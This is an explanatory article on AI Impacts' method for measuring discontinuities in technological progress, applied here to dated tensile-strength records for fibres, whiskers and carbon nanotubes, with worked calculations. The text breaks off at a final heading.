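# Tensile strength records and AI Impacts' test for discontinuous progress

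## How does AI Impacts test for a jump in progress, and has it tested tensile strength?

AI Impacts is a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop. In 2015, its researchers began searching the history of technology for sudden jumps, where ships, explosives or superconductors improved far more in one step than earlier progress suggested they would. The strength of materials seems a natural candidate. Since the nineteenth century, the strongest materials people could make have included steel wire, synthetic fibres, carbon fibre and, more recently, carbon nanotubes, which are cylinders of one or more rolled sheets of carbon atoms, a few nanometres to tens of nanometres wide. These materials are quite different, and the change from one to the next could have raised the record in one leap or in many small steps.

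A disagreement about AI motivated the search. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, Katja Grace and three co-authors argue that if advanced AI arrives in a jump, it is more likely to shift power, come sooner than predicted, take people by surprise and be dangerous. A jump would also make it more useful to research how to prepare or get some warning than to research when the present trend will reach human level. How often jumps happen in other technologies, known as the base rate, could serve as a starting estimate for AI. To find examples, AI Impacts (2015) offered rewards of about $50 to $500 each. It already had two it considered good, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and was already measuring jumps in years' worth of progress at past rates.

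Tensile strength is the greatest pulling force per unit of cross-sectional area that a specimen bears before it breaks. Engineers measure it in gigapascals (GPa). A wire with a tensile strength of 1 GPa and a cross-section of one square millimetre can hold about 100 kilograms. Specific strength, also called strength-to-weight ratio, is tensile strength divided by density.

Tensile strength and specific strength can rank materials differently because specific strength takes density into account. Tensile strength determines how much load a lift cable of a given thickness can carry, but that load includes the cable's own weight, which becomes a large share in a very tall building. A steel cable that breaks at 1 GPa would snap under its own weight at a length of about 13 kilometres, whatever its thickness. An equally strong cable one-fifth as dense would reach 65 kilometres. In *Spider silk is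 a wonder of nature*, the engineer Michelle Oyen puts the tensile strength of one variety of spider silk at just above 1 GPa, which is at best comparable to steel. But silk is several times less dense, so its specific strength is much higher.

### From records to years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019, after the group had tried to make several years of work by different people consistent.

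A researcher first chooses a metric, and nearly any technology has several. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists eight, from cotton ginned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions to the number of injured workers. In an invented example, a researcher who is told that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997 might look up the strength of hooks over time, the cost of hooks per year, or how many fish a single hook could catch. AI Impacts tried to avoid metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as a metric designed to include a jump or one very similar to a metric already known to contain a jump.

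The hard part of applying the test to tensile strength is choosing which specimens to include. A whisker is a tiny, nearly flawless single crystal, far stronger than the same material in bulk. A continuous fibre is one that a manufacturer can spin or draw to any length. The same method could easily give different results for a record series that includes whiskers and single nanotubes than for one limited to continuous fibres.

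For each date, the researchers then enter the best value they are confident somebody had reached. If the sources give a range of 10 to 12 for 1909, they enter 10. If they know only that progress happened between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015. This makes them less likely to overstate a record, but a low entry makes the next record look like a bigger step, so they may add a note where the higher figure is likely and would matter. They search hardest for records from the years just before an apparent jump, because those years determine what progress people should have expected.

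Then a researcher decides what shape the trend so far has, and generally reconsiders at each new record. The choice is between a straight line and an exponential curve, unless the data very clearly follow some other shape. A series that does not bend upward usually counts as linear, and in doubtful cases the group leans towards exponential. The trend need not go back to the oldest record. If a series was basically flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, the researcher may judge a 1992 record against the progress since 1967 alone. It takes two jumps in a row to establish a new, faster trend, so that trend starts with the third point.

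What remains is arithmetic. The previous rate is the average yearly progress between the first and last points of the chosen period. AI Impacts does not fit a line through the points in between. For a linear trend:

previous rate = (last record − first record) ÷ (year of last record − year of first record)

discontinuity = (new record − last record) ÷ previous rate − (year of new record − year of last record)

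For an exponential trend the formulas are the same with the logarithm of each record in place of the record, so that what counts is the percentage gain:

previous rate = ln(last record ÷ first record) ÷ (year of last record − year of first record)

discontinuity = ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ previous rate − (year of new record − year of last record)

AI Impacts illustrates its test with a linear example. The last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been two units a year. A new development reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years, and divides substantial discontinuities into moderate (10 to 100 years) and large (at least 100 years). The one in this example is moderate.

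The choice of curve can matter as much as the data. Suppose the series in that example had begun at 100 units and taken 250 years to reach 600, which is still two units a year. An exponential curve through the same endpoints grows by about 0.7 per cent a year. At that rate the step from 600 to 800 takes 40 years, and the discontinuity shrinks from 95 years to 35. When a metric rises, an exponential curve is steeper at the later endpoint than a straight line through the same two points, so it reaches the new record sooner and the discontinuity is smaller. AI Impacts' habit of choosing the exponential when in doubt therefore makes large discontinuities in strength harder to find.

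The effect reverses for a metric that falls. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere, working outside AI Impacts, applied the approach to the time needed to travel around the Earth. For the liners and trains of 1870, the discontinuity was 740 years using plain travel time and 1,986 years using its logarithm. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, it was 1 year and 27.5 years, so whether his flight counts as a substantial discontinuity depends on a choice made before any calculation. Sempere notes that the plain version would eventually have predicted negative travel times, which is a reason to distrust it here.

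Sometimes neither of the standard curves fits. The British steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was a discontinuity of around 400 years against an exponential trend, but warship sizes had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. AI Impacts reports that the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

Because the rate depends on two points, one doubtful early value can also greatly distort the result. If the first record in the invented series were corrected from 100 units to 200, the linear rate would drop to 1.6 units a year and the discontinuity would grow from 95 years to 120. Any strength series that starts with an old and uncertain figure for wire has this weakness.

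### Short series, standstills and doubtful trends

AI Impacts considers a record as a possible discontinuity only if there are at least two earlier records, since otherwise there is no rate to compare it with. The first strength measurement on a carbon nanotube therefore cannot be a discontinuity in the strength of nanotubes, however high it is. It can only be one in a longer series that includes earlier fibres or whiskers. AI Impacts also sets a point aside when it expects that earlier data are missing. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, were each more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts says its ignorance of early gins could easily explain both.

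When a series has few data points, a longer record of a narrower category can limit how fast the overall record could have been rising. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, but it did have one for the Royal Navy's largest warships. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, the world's largest ship was only about 4 per cent larger than the largest of these warships, and at earlier dates it cannot have been smaller than the navy's largest. The overall record therefore cannot have been rising much faster than the navy's, and the *Great Eastern* was far larger than the navy's rate of growth would predict. The same reasoning would apply to materials. If steel wire was the strongest material made at some date, and its earlier history is known, then the overall record cannot have been rising faster than steel wire's up to that date.

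A jump that only makes up for a long standstill does not count either. The test subtracts the years that passed, so a metric that stays flat for a century and then gains a century's worth of expected progress all at once scores zero. This can be a demanding condition. If a strength record had been growing by 1 per cent a year and then stood for 40 years, a new material would have to beat it by about 49 per cent to get back to the trend, and by about 64 per cent to reach the ten-year threshold. AI Impacts measures how early progress came relative to an extrapolation, so the 49 per cent gain would not count, even though it would surely feel like a breakthrough to the people using the material.

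Finally, a researcher judges, without a formula, whether the jump clearly departs from a well-established trend. If it does, AI Impacts calls the discontinuity robust. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that she made these judgements herself, and that a jump from a noisy, short, sparse or inconsistent series is less surprising, so it has to be larger to stand out. For example, she counts Djoser's pyramid as robust because it was 62.5 metres tall, while the tallest structures had grown only from five metres to thirteen over the previous seven thousand years. The pyramid at Meidum, the next record, was also a large discontinuity by calculation, but she does not count it as robust because it was unclear after Djoser what to expect next.

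Deciding whether a discontinuity is robust is the most subjective part of the method, and it probably matters more for materials than the thresholds do. If a series has only a handful of records spread over a century, measured on different kinds of specimen, careful researchers might disagree about whether even a large discontinuity is robust.

### Where tensile strength stands

AI Impacts does not appear to have tested tensile strength. Its 21 completed case studies cover 38 trends, which it picked largely because they looked likely to jump, and neither tensile strength nor specific strength is among them. The case study index on the AI Impacts wiki has no entry on strength either. The index is incomplete, since it omits the finished study of structure heights, but no study of strength has turned up elsewhere.

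AI Impacts came closest to testing tensile strength in *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020), which lists Kevlar, a synthetic fibre used in body armour, as a suggested discontinuity in the "personal armor protectiveness-to-weight ratio". The only comment is "We have not investigated." A finished study of armour would not have settled the question about tensile strength, because how well a vest protects its wearer also depends on the weave, the number of layers and how the fabric spreads an impact, not just on the force that breaks a single fibre. Someone may have proposed tensile strength itself, since AI Impacts reported around fifty suggestions it had not fully investigated and the list names only 23.

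The finished studies of bridges and tall structures are poor substitutes for a study of tensile strength, even though both kinds of structure depend on strong materials. The only bridge whose span Grace considers clearly out of line with the earlier trend is the George Washington Bridge in New York. She points to its busy location and a new theory of bridge design that allowed an unusually thin deck without the usual trusses, but does not mention stronger steel. A span record can jump without any change in the strength record, and presumably the reverse happens too.

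The project did test one property of materials, the highest temperature at which any of them superconducts (carries electricity without resistance). The record had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin, and the following year a related compound, YBa2Cu3O7, did so above 90. AI Impacts calculates that the 1987 jump equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and Grace judged it robust. The method can therefore find a large jump in a measured property of materials, given a reasonably orderly series of earlier records. This result doesn't show whether tensile strength has also jumped.

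AI Impacts has therefore not published an estimate of how many years of progress steel wire, Kevlar, carbon fibre or nanotubes represented, or a verdict on whether any of them was a robust discontinuity. Anyone with dated records can apply the published method, as Sempere did for circumnavigation, but whoever applies it to tensile strength has to choose the specimens, the starting year and the curve, and is responsible for those choices.

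## What were the strength records, from steel wire to carbon nanotubes?

Drawn steel wire breaks at 2 to 2.5 GPa, according to *Large chunks of very strong steel* (Bhadeshia, 2004). In 1956 Brenner reported an iron whisker that withstood 13.1 GPa. Although both are mostly iron, the whisker was at least five times as strong because it was thinner than a hundredth of a millimetre and nearly free of flaws.

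### Why small specimens are stronger

A perfect crystal would break only when the load overcame the bonds across a whole plane of atoms at once. In *Bulk Nanocrystalline Steel* (2005), Bhadeshia puts that limit at 21 GPa for iron. Real materials fail at much lower loads because they contain flaws, such as cracks, voids, missing atoms and dislocations (lines of misaligned atoms that let one layer slip over the next a row at a time). The bonds next to a crack take on the load of the broken ones, so they break next and the crack grows. *Interfacial Mechanical Behaviors in Carbon Nanotube Assemblies* (2017) describes a simulation in which removing just one atom cut a nanotube's strength by about a quarter.

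A fibre under tension fails at its worst flaw, so a shorter specimen is likely to be stronger. If serious flaws occur at random, on average one per centimetre, the chance that a piece L centimetres long has none is e^(−L). That is about 90 per cent for a one-millimetre piece and about one in 22,000 for a ten-centimetre piece. A thinner specimen is also likely to be stronger, because it has less surface and volume where flaws can occur.

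Early whisker experiments fit this explanation. In a Soviet review, *Filamentary Crystals with Almost the Theoretical Strength of Perfect Crystals* (1959), Nadgornyi, Osip'yan and colleagues report that whiskers weaken as they thicken, and are close to ordinary crystals in strength when 25 to 50 micrometres thick. Brenner stretched metal whiskers until part of the crystal slipped. When he removed that part, the remainder withstood a high stress before slipping, sometimes higher than the original whisker had.

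Some flaws are unavoidable because heat alone knocks atoms out of place. Bhadeshia gives the fraction missing as roughly e^(−g/kT), where g is the energy needed to create a gap, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature at which the material forms. He applies this to a proposed 5,000-kilogram nanotube cable for a space elevator, with a generous 7 electronvolts for g. At 2,000 kelvin the formula gives about 600 billion missing atoms. He notes that measured nanotubes are often much weaker than predicted by models in which a single missing atom reduces a tube's strength by a quarter, and infers that they have worse defects than single missing atoms.

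Steel wire gets its strength in nearly the opposite way. Drawing the metal through ever smaller holes fills it with so many dislocations that they block one another. Kobe Steel's Scifer, a steel thread drawn from a 10-millimetre rod to strands about 8 micrometres across, reaches 5.5 GPa. Because its strength comes from defects rather than their absence, a longer piece tests about as strong as a short one. But nobody can make a thick bar this way.

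### Continuous fibres

Nylon and glass fibre both went on sale in the late 1930s. Strong nylon yarn breaks at around 0.9 GPa, so it never matched steel wire's tensile strength, but it is about a seventh as dense and has a clearly higher specific strength. Glass fibre reaches 3.7 GPa in tests tabulated in *Carbon nanotube fibers with dynamic strength up to 14 GPa* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, *Science*, 2024).

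The next synthetic fibres came from straightening polymer molecules so that the load falls on the strong bonds along each chain. Kevlar's molecules are stiff rods that line up by themselves in solution. DuPont first made it in the 1960s and commercialised it in the 1970s, according to the National Academies' *High-Performance Fibers*. Polyethylene, the plastic used in milk jugs, has floppy molecules. In the early 1980s, Smith and Lemstra in the Netherlands found that they could spin it from a very dilute solution and then draw the gel to 50 or 100 times its length, which pulls the molecules nearly straight. The resulting fibre has a tensile strength of about 3.6 GPa, compared with 4.2 GPa for the Kevlar 29 that Zhang and colleagues tested. Per unit of weight, the polyethylene fibre is more than a quarter stronger, because its density is only 0.97 grams per cubic centimetre.

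Zylon, which the Japanese company Toyobo began selling in 1998, reaches a tensile strength of 5.8 GPa. It turned out to be a poor choice for body armour because ultraviolet light and moisture weaken it over time, which a single strength test doesn't measure.

Modern carbon fibre also dates from the 1960s. Manufacturers make the strong kind by heating a stretched polymer, polyacrylonitrile, until little but carbon remains. Different grades trade strength against stiffness. Zhang and colleagues list M60J, a very stiff grade, at 3.8 GPa and T1100G, which is little more than half as stiff, at 7.0 GPa. In 2023 Toray, which makes both, announced a stronger grade, T1200, at about 8 GPa. Because strength varies by grade, a record series has to follow the strongest grade at each date.

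Strength measurements of the same product also differ between laboratories. Zhang and colleagues quote 5.8 GPa for Zylon from an earlier review, but measured 6.5 GPa themselves on fibres of the same polymer. This 12 per cent difference is about as large as the increase in strength from T1100G to T1200.

### Iron and graphite whiskers

Brenner tested more than 70 whiskers of iron, copper and silver. His apparatus took crystals 1 to 4 millimetres long and 1.2 to 15 micrometres thick. He glued each one between two mounts and increased the pull smoothly by drawing a magnet into a coil. He calculated strength by dividing the greatest load by the cross-section measured under a microscope, with an estimated error of ±10 per cent.

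The 13.1 GPa came from the best iron whisker, which was 1.6 micrometres thick. (Bhadeshia gives a similar figure as the whisker's length, which must be a mistake for its diameter.) The best copper whisker reached 2.9 GPa and the best silver one 1.7 GPa. Ordinary single crystals of iron break at around 0.2 GPa. The whisker figures are for the strongest individual samples, and Nadgornyi and colleagues warn that whiskers in general withstand stresses several times smaller. That is acceptable for a record series, since a record is the best case.

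Graphite whiskers were stronger still. Roger Bacon, at the National Carbon Company in Ohio, grew them in a high-pressure electric arc, up to 3 centimetres long and a few micrometres thick. The 1959 review lists their strength as 2,100 kilograms per square millimetre, or 20.6 GPa. Bacon's full account the following year gives strengths of up to 2,000 kilograms per square millimetre, or 19.6 GPa, so about 20 GPa is a safe value to enter.

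His whiskers were rolled-up sheets of graphite, similar to carbon nanotubes but thicker. The obvious use for them was to reinforce another material, and the US Bureau of Mines expected whiskers to make stronger composites than ordinary fibres because their structure is closer to perfect. But they never became a continuous fibre.

### What the 63 GPa nanotube measurement means

The strength most often quoted for nanotubes, 63 GPa, comes from *Strength and Breaking Mechanism of Multiwalled Carbon Nanotubes Under Tensile Load* (Yu, Lourie and colleagues, *Science*, January 2000). A multiwalled nanotube consists of tubes nested inside one another. Inside an electron microscope, the researchers used spots of carbon deposit to attach each nanotube between two tiny probes, one stiff and one flexible. They then moved the stiff probe away and determined the force from how much the flexible one bent.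 About half of the tubes came loose before they broke. The other 19 broke at stresses from 11 to 63 GPa.

Yu and colleagues calculated those stresses for the outermost layer alone, dividing the force by the area of a single ring of carbon 0.34 nanometres thick. They did this because only that layer stuck firmly to the carbon deposit. The layers inside it slide easily, so it took the load, snapped, and slid off them. For at least 16 of the 19 tubes, the two fragments together were far longer than the stretch of tube that had been under load, which is consistent with this sliding.

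They report strengths of only 1.4 to 2.9 GPa when the force is divided by the tube's full cross-section. That range matches the four tubes for which they had complete stretching curves, which did not include the 63 GPa tube. The 63 GPa tube was 20 nanometres wide and broke at 1,340 nanonewtons. Dividing that force by the area of the whole circle gives about 4.3 GPa, roughly the strength of Kevlar.

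Both numbers are correct. The larger one is evidence of how strong a sheet of carbon can be, while the smaller one is the strength an engineer would get from that tube, held in that way, if its inner layers added bulk but no strength.

Confusing the outer-layer stress with the whole-tube stress causes the largest errors in tables of specific strength. A widely copied value of about 46 GPa per gram per cubic centimetre comes from dividing roughly this outer-layer stress by a density of 1.34. Solid graphite has a density of about 2.26, so 1.34 must include empty space, which the stress calculation excludes. Using graphite's density gives 28 for the outer layer, and the figure for the whole tube is about 2.

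In a companion experiment, reported in *Tensile Loading of Ropes of Single Wall Carbon Nanotubes* (2000), Yu, Files and colleagues pulled 15 ropes of single-walled tubes and obtained strengths of 13 to 52 GPa, with a mean of 30 GPa. These figures have a similar complication, because they depend on the assumption that only the tubes around the edge of each rope carried the load.

In 2008, Bei Peng, Horacio Espinosa and colleagues at Northwestern University measured strengths much closer to theoretical predictions. They tested nearly undamaged multiwalled tubes and used high-resolution images to count the broken layers. A single layer failed at about 100 GPa after stretching by 11 per cent, according to Nanowerk's *Measured properties of carbon nanotubes match theoretical predictions*. Espinosa said the main result was the agreement with quantum-mechanical calculations. The group also found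 that irradiating a tube with electrons increased the load it could carry. They attributed this to links between the layers, which let more layers share the load.

Bhadeshia's 2005 lecture had already listed an even higher value, 150 GPa, for a tube only 460 nanometres long. If that value is correct, neither the 2008 result nor any result described below set a record for single tubes. The measurement is somewhat suspect because it exceeds the 130 GPa he quotes as the calculated breaking strength. But calculated limits vary from around 100 GPa to the 300 GPa that Yu and colleagues derive from a simple extrapolation, so it isn't obviously wrong.

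### From one tube to a usable fibre

In the same lecture, Bhadeshia said that nanotube strength fell quickly with length. Tubes several micrometres long had strengths of 20 to 63 GPa, while ropes a millimetre or two long had strengths of 3.6 GPa or less. He concluded that no carbon tube longer than 2 millimetres could match iron.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Carbon nanotube bundles with tensile strength over 80 GPa*, then showed that long nanotubes can be strong too. They grew almost flawless tubes centimetres long and hung a 1.5-millimetre section across a slit. They pushed its middle sideways with a probe until it snapped, and calculated the tension from the force and deflection. A single tube withstood 121.6 GPa based on the cross-sectional area of its wall, or 78.7 GPa if the hollow core is included. Bhadeshia's list gave a strength of 3.6 GPa at the same length.

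Bundling the tubes reduced this strength, because some tubes were tauter than others and broke first. Bundles of two, three and seven tubes reached 92, 82 and 70 GPa respectively. Bai and colleagues repeatedly tightened and relaxed other bundles of the same sizes to even out the slack, and these reached 107, 99 and 88 GPa. These figures again count only the cross-sectional area of the carbon walls. If the hollow cores and the gaps between tubes are included, the treated seven-tube bundle comes to 48 GPa. Physics Today's *Carbon nanotubes share the load* (2018) reports about 43 GPa for the method, at least five times the strength of other engineering fibres.

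The bundle was "centimetre-long", but the tested section was shorter. The treated seven-tube bundle broke under about 1.4 micronewtons, the weight of 0.14 milligrams. A usable fibre contains vast numbers of tubes, most of them short, and these slide past one another long before they break. In Nano Magazine's *New tricks help find the large-scale strength of nanofibers*, Rufan Zhang, who worked on the bundles, put the strength of almost all earlier nanotube fibres at 0.5 to 8.8 GPa.

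In the 2024 *Science* paper, Zhang and colleagues narrowed the gap by processing a continuous nanotube fibre that initially broke at 1.8 GPa. Slowly stretching it in acid to align the tubes raised its strength to 4.5 GPa. Adding a little of the polymer used in Zylon, which helps the tubes grip one another, raised it to 5.7 GPa, and rolling the fibre flat to close the remaining gaps raised it to 8.2 GPa. Part of the gain came from squeezing out empty space. Specific strength, which ignores such space, rose about 3.4-fold, while tensile strength rose 4.6-fold. The final fibre broke at 2.46 newtons, the weight of about 250 grams.

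The 14 GPa in the paper's title comes from a much faster test. The slow test stretched the fibre by 0.1 per cent of its length per second, and the fast test stretched it at a rate of about 1,400 times its length per second. The team's simulations suggest that the fibre is much stronger in the fast test because the tubes have no time to slide. About 60 per cent of them break, compared with about 6 per cent under slow loading, where the rest slide. Other fibres gain far less from speed. Kevlar 29, for example, went from 4.2 to 4.6 GPa in the same tests. The fast value is relevant to armour, but it does not belong in a record series alongside slow tests.

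*Polymer-Carbon Nanotube Composite Fibers with Ultrahigh Dynamic Strength* (Shi, Sun and Zhang, 2025) calls the 14 GPa unprecedented. The 8.2 GPa measured in slow pulling has a weaker claim to be a record, since Rufan Zhang's range already reached 8.8 GPa in 2018. It is also barely above the strength of Toray's T1200. In *Fabricating Ultrastrong Carbon Nanotube Fibers via a Microwave Welding Interface*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used microwaves to strengthen the links between tubes in another fibre, which reached 6.7 GPa in slow pulling and 9.5 GPa in fast pulling. Nanotube fibres have therefore only matched carbon fibre in tensile strength, but they clearly lead in specific strength, at 5.8 for the 8.2 GPa fibre against 3.9 for T1100G.

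In their review *Industrial Adoption of Carbon Nanotubes*, Goerzen, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) estimate that densely packed, well-aligned tubes keep roughly 10 to 20 per cent of their nanoscale performance at large scale. The 8.2 GPa fibre has about 8 per cent of the strength of Peng's single layer, or 13 per cent of its strength per unit weight. Making a solid part loses more strength. The best nanotube-yarn laminate in a 2024 article in *Advanced Materials & Processes* had a specific strength of 1.71, below its theoretical maximum because the yarns did not share the load well.

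### The dated values

The table lists continuous fibres first, then whiskers, nanotubes and bundles. All the values come from slow tests. "By" before a date means that it is the earliest date the source supports, but the first measurement or sale may be older. This follows AI Impacts' rule of using the latest possible date. Specific strength is strength in GPa divided by density in grams per cubic centimetre. For graphite whiskers and nanotubes, the density is that of solid graphite and the stress is that on the carbon alone, unless noted otherwise.

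| Date | Material | Tensile strength (GPa) | Density (g/cm³) | Specific strength | Specimen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1930s | Nylon | about 0.9 | 1.14 | 0.8 | Continuous fibre | Typical value for strong yarn |
| Late 1930s | Glass | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 | Continuous fibre | Zhang and colleagues |
| 1970s | Kevlar 29 | 4.2 | 1.45 | 2.9 | Continuous fibre | Zhang and colleagues |
| Early 1980s | Gel-spun polyethylene | 3.6 | 0.97 | 3.7 | Continuous fibre | Zhang and colleagues |
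| 1998 | Zylon | 5.8 | 1.54 | 3.8 | Continuous fibre | Zhang and colleagues |
| By 2004 | Drawn steel wire | 2–2.5 | 7.9 | 0.3 | Continuous wire | Bhadeshia |
| By 2004 | Scifer steel | 5.5 | 7.9 | 0.7 | Continuous thread | Bhadeshia |
| By 2022 | T1100G carbon fibre | 7.0 | 1.80 | 3.9 | Continuous fibre | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2023 | T1200 carbon fibre | about 8 | – | – | Continuous fibre | Toray's announcement |
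| 2024 | Microwave-welded nanotube fibre | 6.7 | – | – | Continuous fibre | Huang and colleagues |
| 2024 | Rolled nanotube fibre | 8.2 | 1.40–1.43 | 5.8 | Continuous fibre | Zhang and colleagues |
| 1956 | Iron | 13.1 | 7.9 | 1.7 | Whisker | Nadgornyi and colleagues |
| By 1959 | Graphite | about 20 | 2.26 | 9 | Whisker | Nadgornyi and colleagues |
| 2000 | Multiwalled nanotube, outer layer | 63 | 2.26 | 28 | Single tube | Yu and colleagues |
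| 2000 | The same tube, full section | about 4.3 | 2.26 | about 2 | Single tube | Calculated from Yu and colleagues |
| By 2005 | Multiwalled nanotube, 460 nm long | 150 | 2.26 | 66 | Single tube | Bhadeshia |
| 2008 | Multiwalled nanotube, one layer | about 100 | 2.26 | 44 | Single tube | Nanowerk |
| 2018 | Ultralong nanotube | 121.6 | 2.26 | 54 | Single tube | Bai and colleagues |
| 2018 | Seven ultralong nanotubes | 88 | 2.26 | 39 | Bundle | Bai and colleagues |

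The older rows for continuous fibres are the least reliable because they pair the date a material first appeared with the strength of a much later sample. The Kevlar 29 that Zhang and colleagues tested may well be stronger than the first Kevlar on sale, and a commonly quoted value for Kevlar is 3.6 GPa rather than 4.2. Using 4.2 GPa for the 1970s could therefore exaggerate Kevlar's jump and understate the progress that followed. The steel dates, by contrast, are too late, since wire of this strength probably existed decades before 2004. If Scifer predates Zylon, steel rather than a synthetic fibre may have held the record for continuous fibres for part of the late twentieth century.

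## Did any material break the earlier trend?

Whether carbon nanotubes broke the trend in strength depends mostly on which earlier records they are compared with. The 63 GPa nanotube of 2000 was late relative to the trend for whiskers, but between 44 and almost 1,000 years early relative to the trend for continuous fibres. These are new calculations using AI Impacts' published formulas, not AI Impacts' own results, and someone else could reasonably choose different inputs.

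Toray has made its T300 carbon fibre since 1971, and its *Carbon Fiber Card* lists a strength of 3.53 GPa and a density of 1.76 grams per cubic centimetre. These present-day figures are probably about right for the time, since *Tensile Properties of an Ultrahigh-Strength Graphite Fiber in an Epoxy Matrix* (1975) reports 3.57 GPa for a similar fibre. Toray developed T1000 in 1986 (Toray, 2023). The card lists only a later version, T1000G, at 6.37 GPa. That is a lower-end figure, but it is still higher than those for Scifer and Zylon, so neither steel nor Zylon can have held the record for continuous fibres after 1986. T1100G, at 7.0 GPa, followed in 2014.

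Vague dates are entered as the latest year they allow, so glass fibre is dated 1939 and Kevlar 1979. Steel wire has no dated early value. IPWatchdog's *Evolution of Tech* (2016) gives up to 2 GPa for steel, but the 1900 date used for that value is a guess, so the rows that start with steel are the least reliable.

| Measure | New record | Trend starts with | Years ahead, linear | Years ahead, exponential |
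|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensile strength | Iron whisker, 1956 | Steel wire, 1900 | 199 | 63 |
| Tensile strength | Nanotube (outer layer), 2000 | Iron whisker, 1956 | −22 | −33 |
| Tensile strength | Nanotube (outer layer), 2000 | T300, 1971 | 285 | 44 |
| Tensile strength | Nanotube (outer layer), 2000 | Glass fibre, 1939 | 983 | 184 |
| Tensile strength | Kevlar, 1979 | Steel wire, 1900 | −29 | −32 |
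| Tensile strength | T1000, 1986 | Steel wire, 1900 | 71 | 37 |
| Tensile strength | Rolled nanotube fibre, 2024 | T300, 1971 | 1 | 1 |
| Specific strength | Kevlar, 1979 | Steel wire, 1900 | 28 | 5 |
| Specific strength | Nanotube (outer layer), 2000 | T300, 1971 | 368 | 84 |
| Specific strength | Rolled nanotube fibre, 2024 | T300, 1971 | 28 | 16 |

### Any specimen, whiskers included

If any specimen counts, however small, the records before 2000 are the iron whisker of 1956 at 13.1 GPa and the graphite whisker of 1959 at about 20 GPa. On a linear trend:

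previous rate = (20 − 13.1) ÷ (1959 − 1956) = 2.3 GPa a year

discontinuity = (63 − 20) ÷ 2.3 − (2000 − 1959) = 18.7 − 41 = −22 years

A linear trend of 2.3 GPa a year would have put the record at 114 GPa by 2000, so a 63 GPa nanotube fell well below it. An exponential trend is even less plausible, since it predicts about 6,500 GPa for 2000, roughly twenty times the highest theoretical estimate for a nanotube. Three years of whisker research in the 1950s are too short a basis for extrapolating four decades ahead.

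Even if the series starts earlier, with glass fibre in 1939 or steel wire in 1900, the nanotube is still late on an exponential curve, which AI Impacts' rules favour because both longer series bend sharply upward before 2000. On a linear trend, the nanotube would be 12 years ahead with the 1939 start and about 100 years ahead with the 1900 start.

Steel wire and glass fibre had improved so slowly that the iron whisker, at 13.1 GPa, was 63 years ahead of an exponential trend and 199 years ahead of a linear one. That looks like a bigger break than the nanotube, but most of the increase came from testing a different kind of object, a crystal a few millimetres long instead of wire or fibre on a spool. The series is also probably missing earlier laboratory tests on tiny specimens, and AI Impacts sets a data point aside when it expects earlier results to be missing.

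There may also have been a jump just after 2000. Bhadeshia listed a strength of 150 GPa for a very short nanotube, a value that probably comes from Demczyk, Wang and colleagues (2002). Their paper, *Direct mechanical measurement of the tensile strength and elastic modulus*, describes pulling and bending single tubes inside an electron microscope. If the trend is taken from the iron whisker onwards, the value is 75 years ahead of a linear trend and 22 years ahead of an exponential one. The linear trend is more appropriate because progress from 1959 to 2000 was slower than before and the series no longer curved upward. The jump would therefore be a moderate discontinuity if the doubtful measurement is right. Without that measurement, the next record is the 100 GPa layer of 2008, which is 25 years ahead of a linear trend and 5 years ahead of an exponential one.

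### One nanotube against continuous fibres

Comparing the same nanotube with continuous fibres produces the dramatic numbers. From T300 to T1000, carbon fibre gained 2.84 GPa in 15 years:

linear: previous rate = (6.37 − 3.53) ÷ 15 = 0.189 GPa a year

discontinuity = (63 − 6.37) ÷ 0.189 − 14 = 285 years

exponential: previous rate = ln(6.37 ÷ 3.53) ÷ 15 = 0.0394 a year

discontinuity = ln(63 ÷ 6.37) ÷ 0.0394 − 14 = 44 years

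The T1000 of 1986 may have been stronger than today's T1000G. If its strength was 7 GPa, the discontinuity would fall to 228 years on a linear trend and 34 years on an exponential one, which would still count as large and moderate, respectively.

The result would still be moderate without the one exceptional tube. Any strength above about 16 GPa in 2000 would have been at least ten years ahead of the exponential trend, and all seven tubes in the partial list that Yu and colleagues printed were at 20 GPa or more. A large discontinuity would have required about 565 GPa, and even a tube at the 300 GPa that they derived from theory would have been only 84 years ahead. Strength has a physical limit, so it can't show the thousand-year jumps that AI Impacts found in explosives unless the earlier trend was very slow.

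The earlier trend was very slow if the series starts with glass. At 3.7 GPa, glass fibre was already slightly stronger than T300, so strictly speaking T300 never set a record. The record then runs from glass in 1939 to Kevlar to T1000, and the nanotube is 184 years ahead even on an exponential curve. T1000 is a single jump, which is not enough for AI Impacts to recognise a new trend, and this favours starting with glass. But Toray's card also lists grades between T300 and T1000G in strength, such as T800H at 5.49 GPa. If some of those came out before 1986, carbon fibre had been improving steadily for years and 1971 is the fairer start. That seems more plausible, but the card doesn't give launch dates to confirm it.

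The discontinuity depends on using 63 GPa, the stress on the tube's outer layer alone. The tube would not have set a record if its strength were calculated over its full cross-section, because it would then be weaker than T1000.

Specimen length also matters, because carbon fibre tests much stronger in short pieces, and the section of nanotube under load was 6.9 micrometres long. *High strength and high modulus carbon fibers* describes a fibre with a normal strength of 5.5 to 5.8 GPa that reached 12.1 GPa in short pieces. *Pioneering the carbon fiber frontier* (2024) gives 18 GPa for T1200, nominally an 8 GPa fibre, when the test covers only tens of micrometres. If T300 and T1000 would have gained by the same factor of 2.25 as T1200, the nanotube's lead shrinks from 285 to 100 years on a linear trend, and from 44 to 24 years on an exponential one. This correction is rough, since older fibres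 had different flaws, but it suggests that a good part of the jump came from switching to a tiny specimen.

### Continuous fibres only

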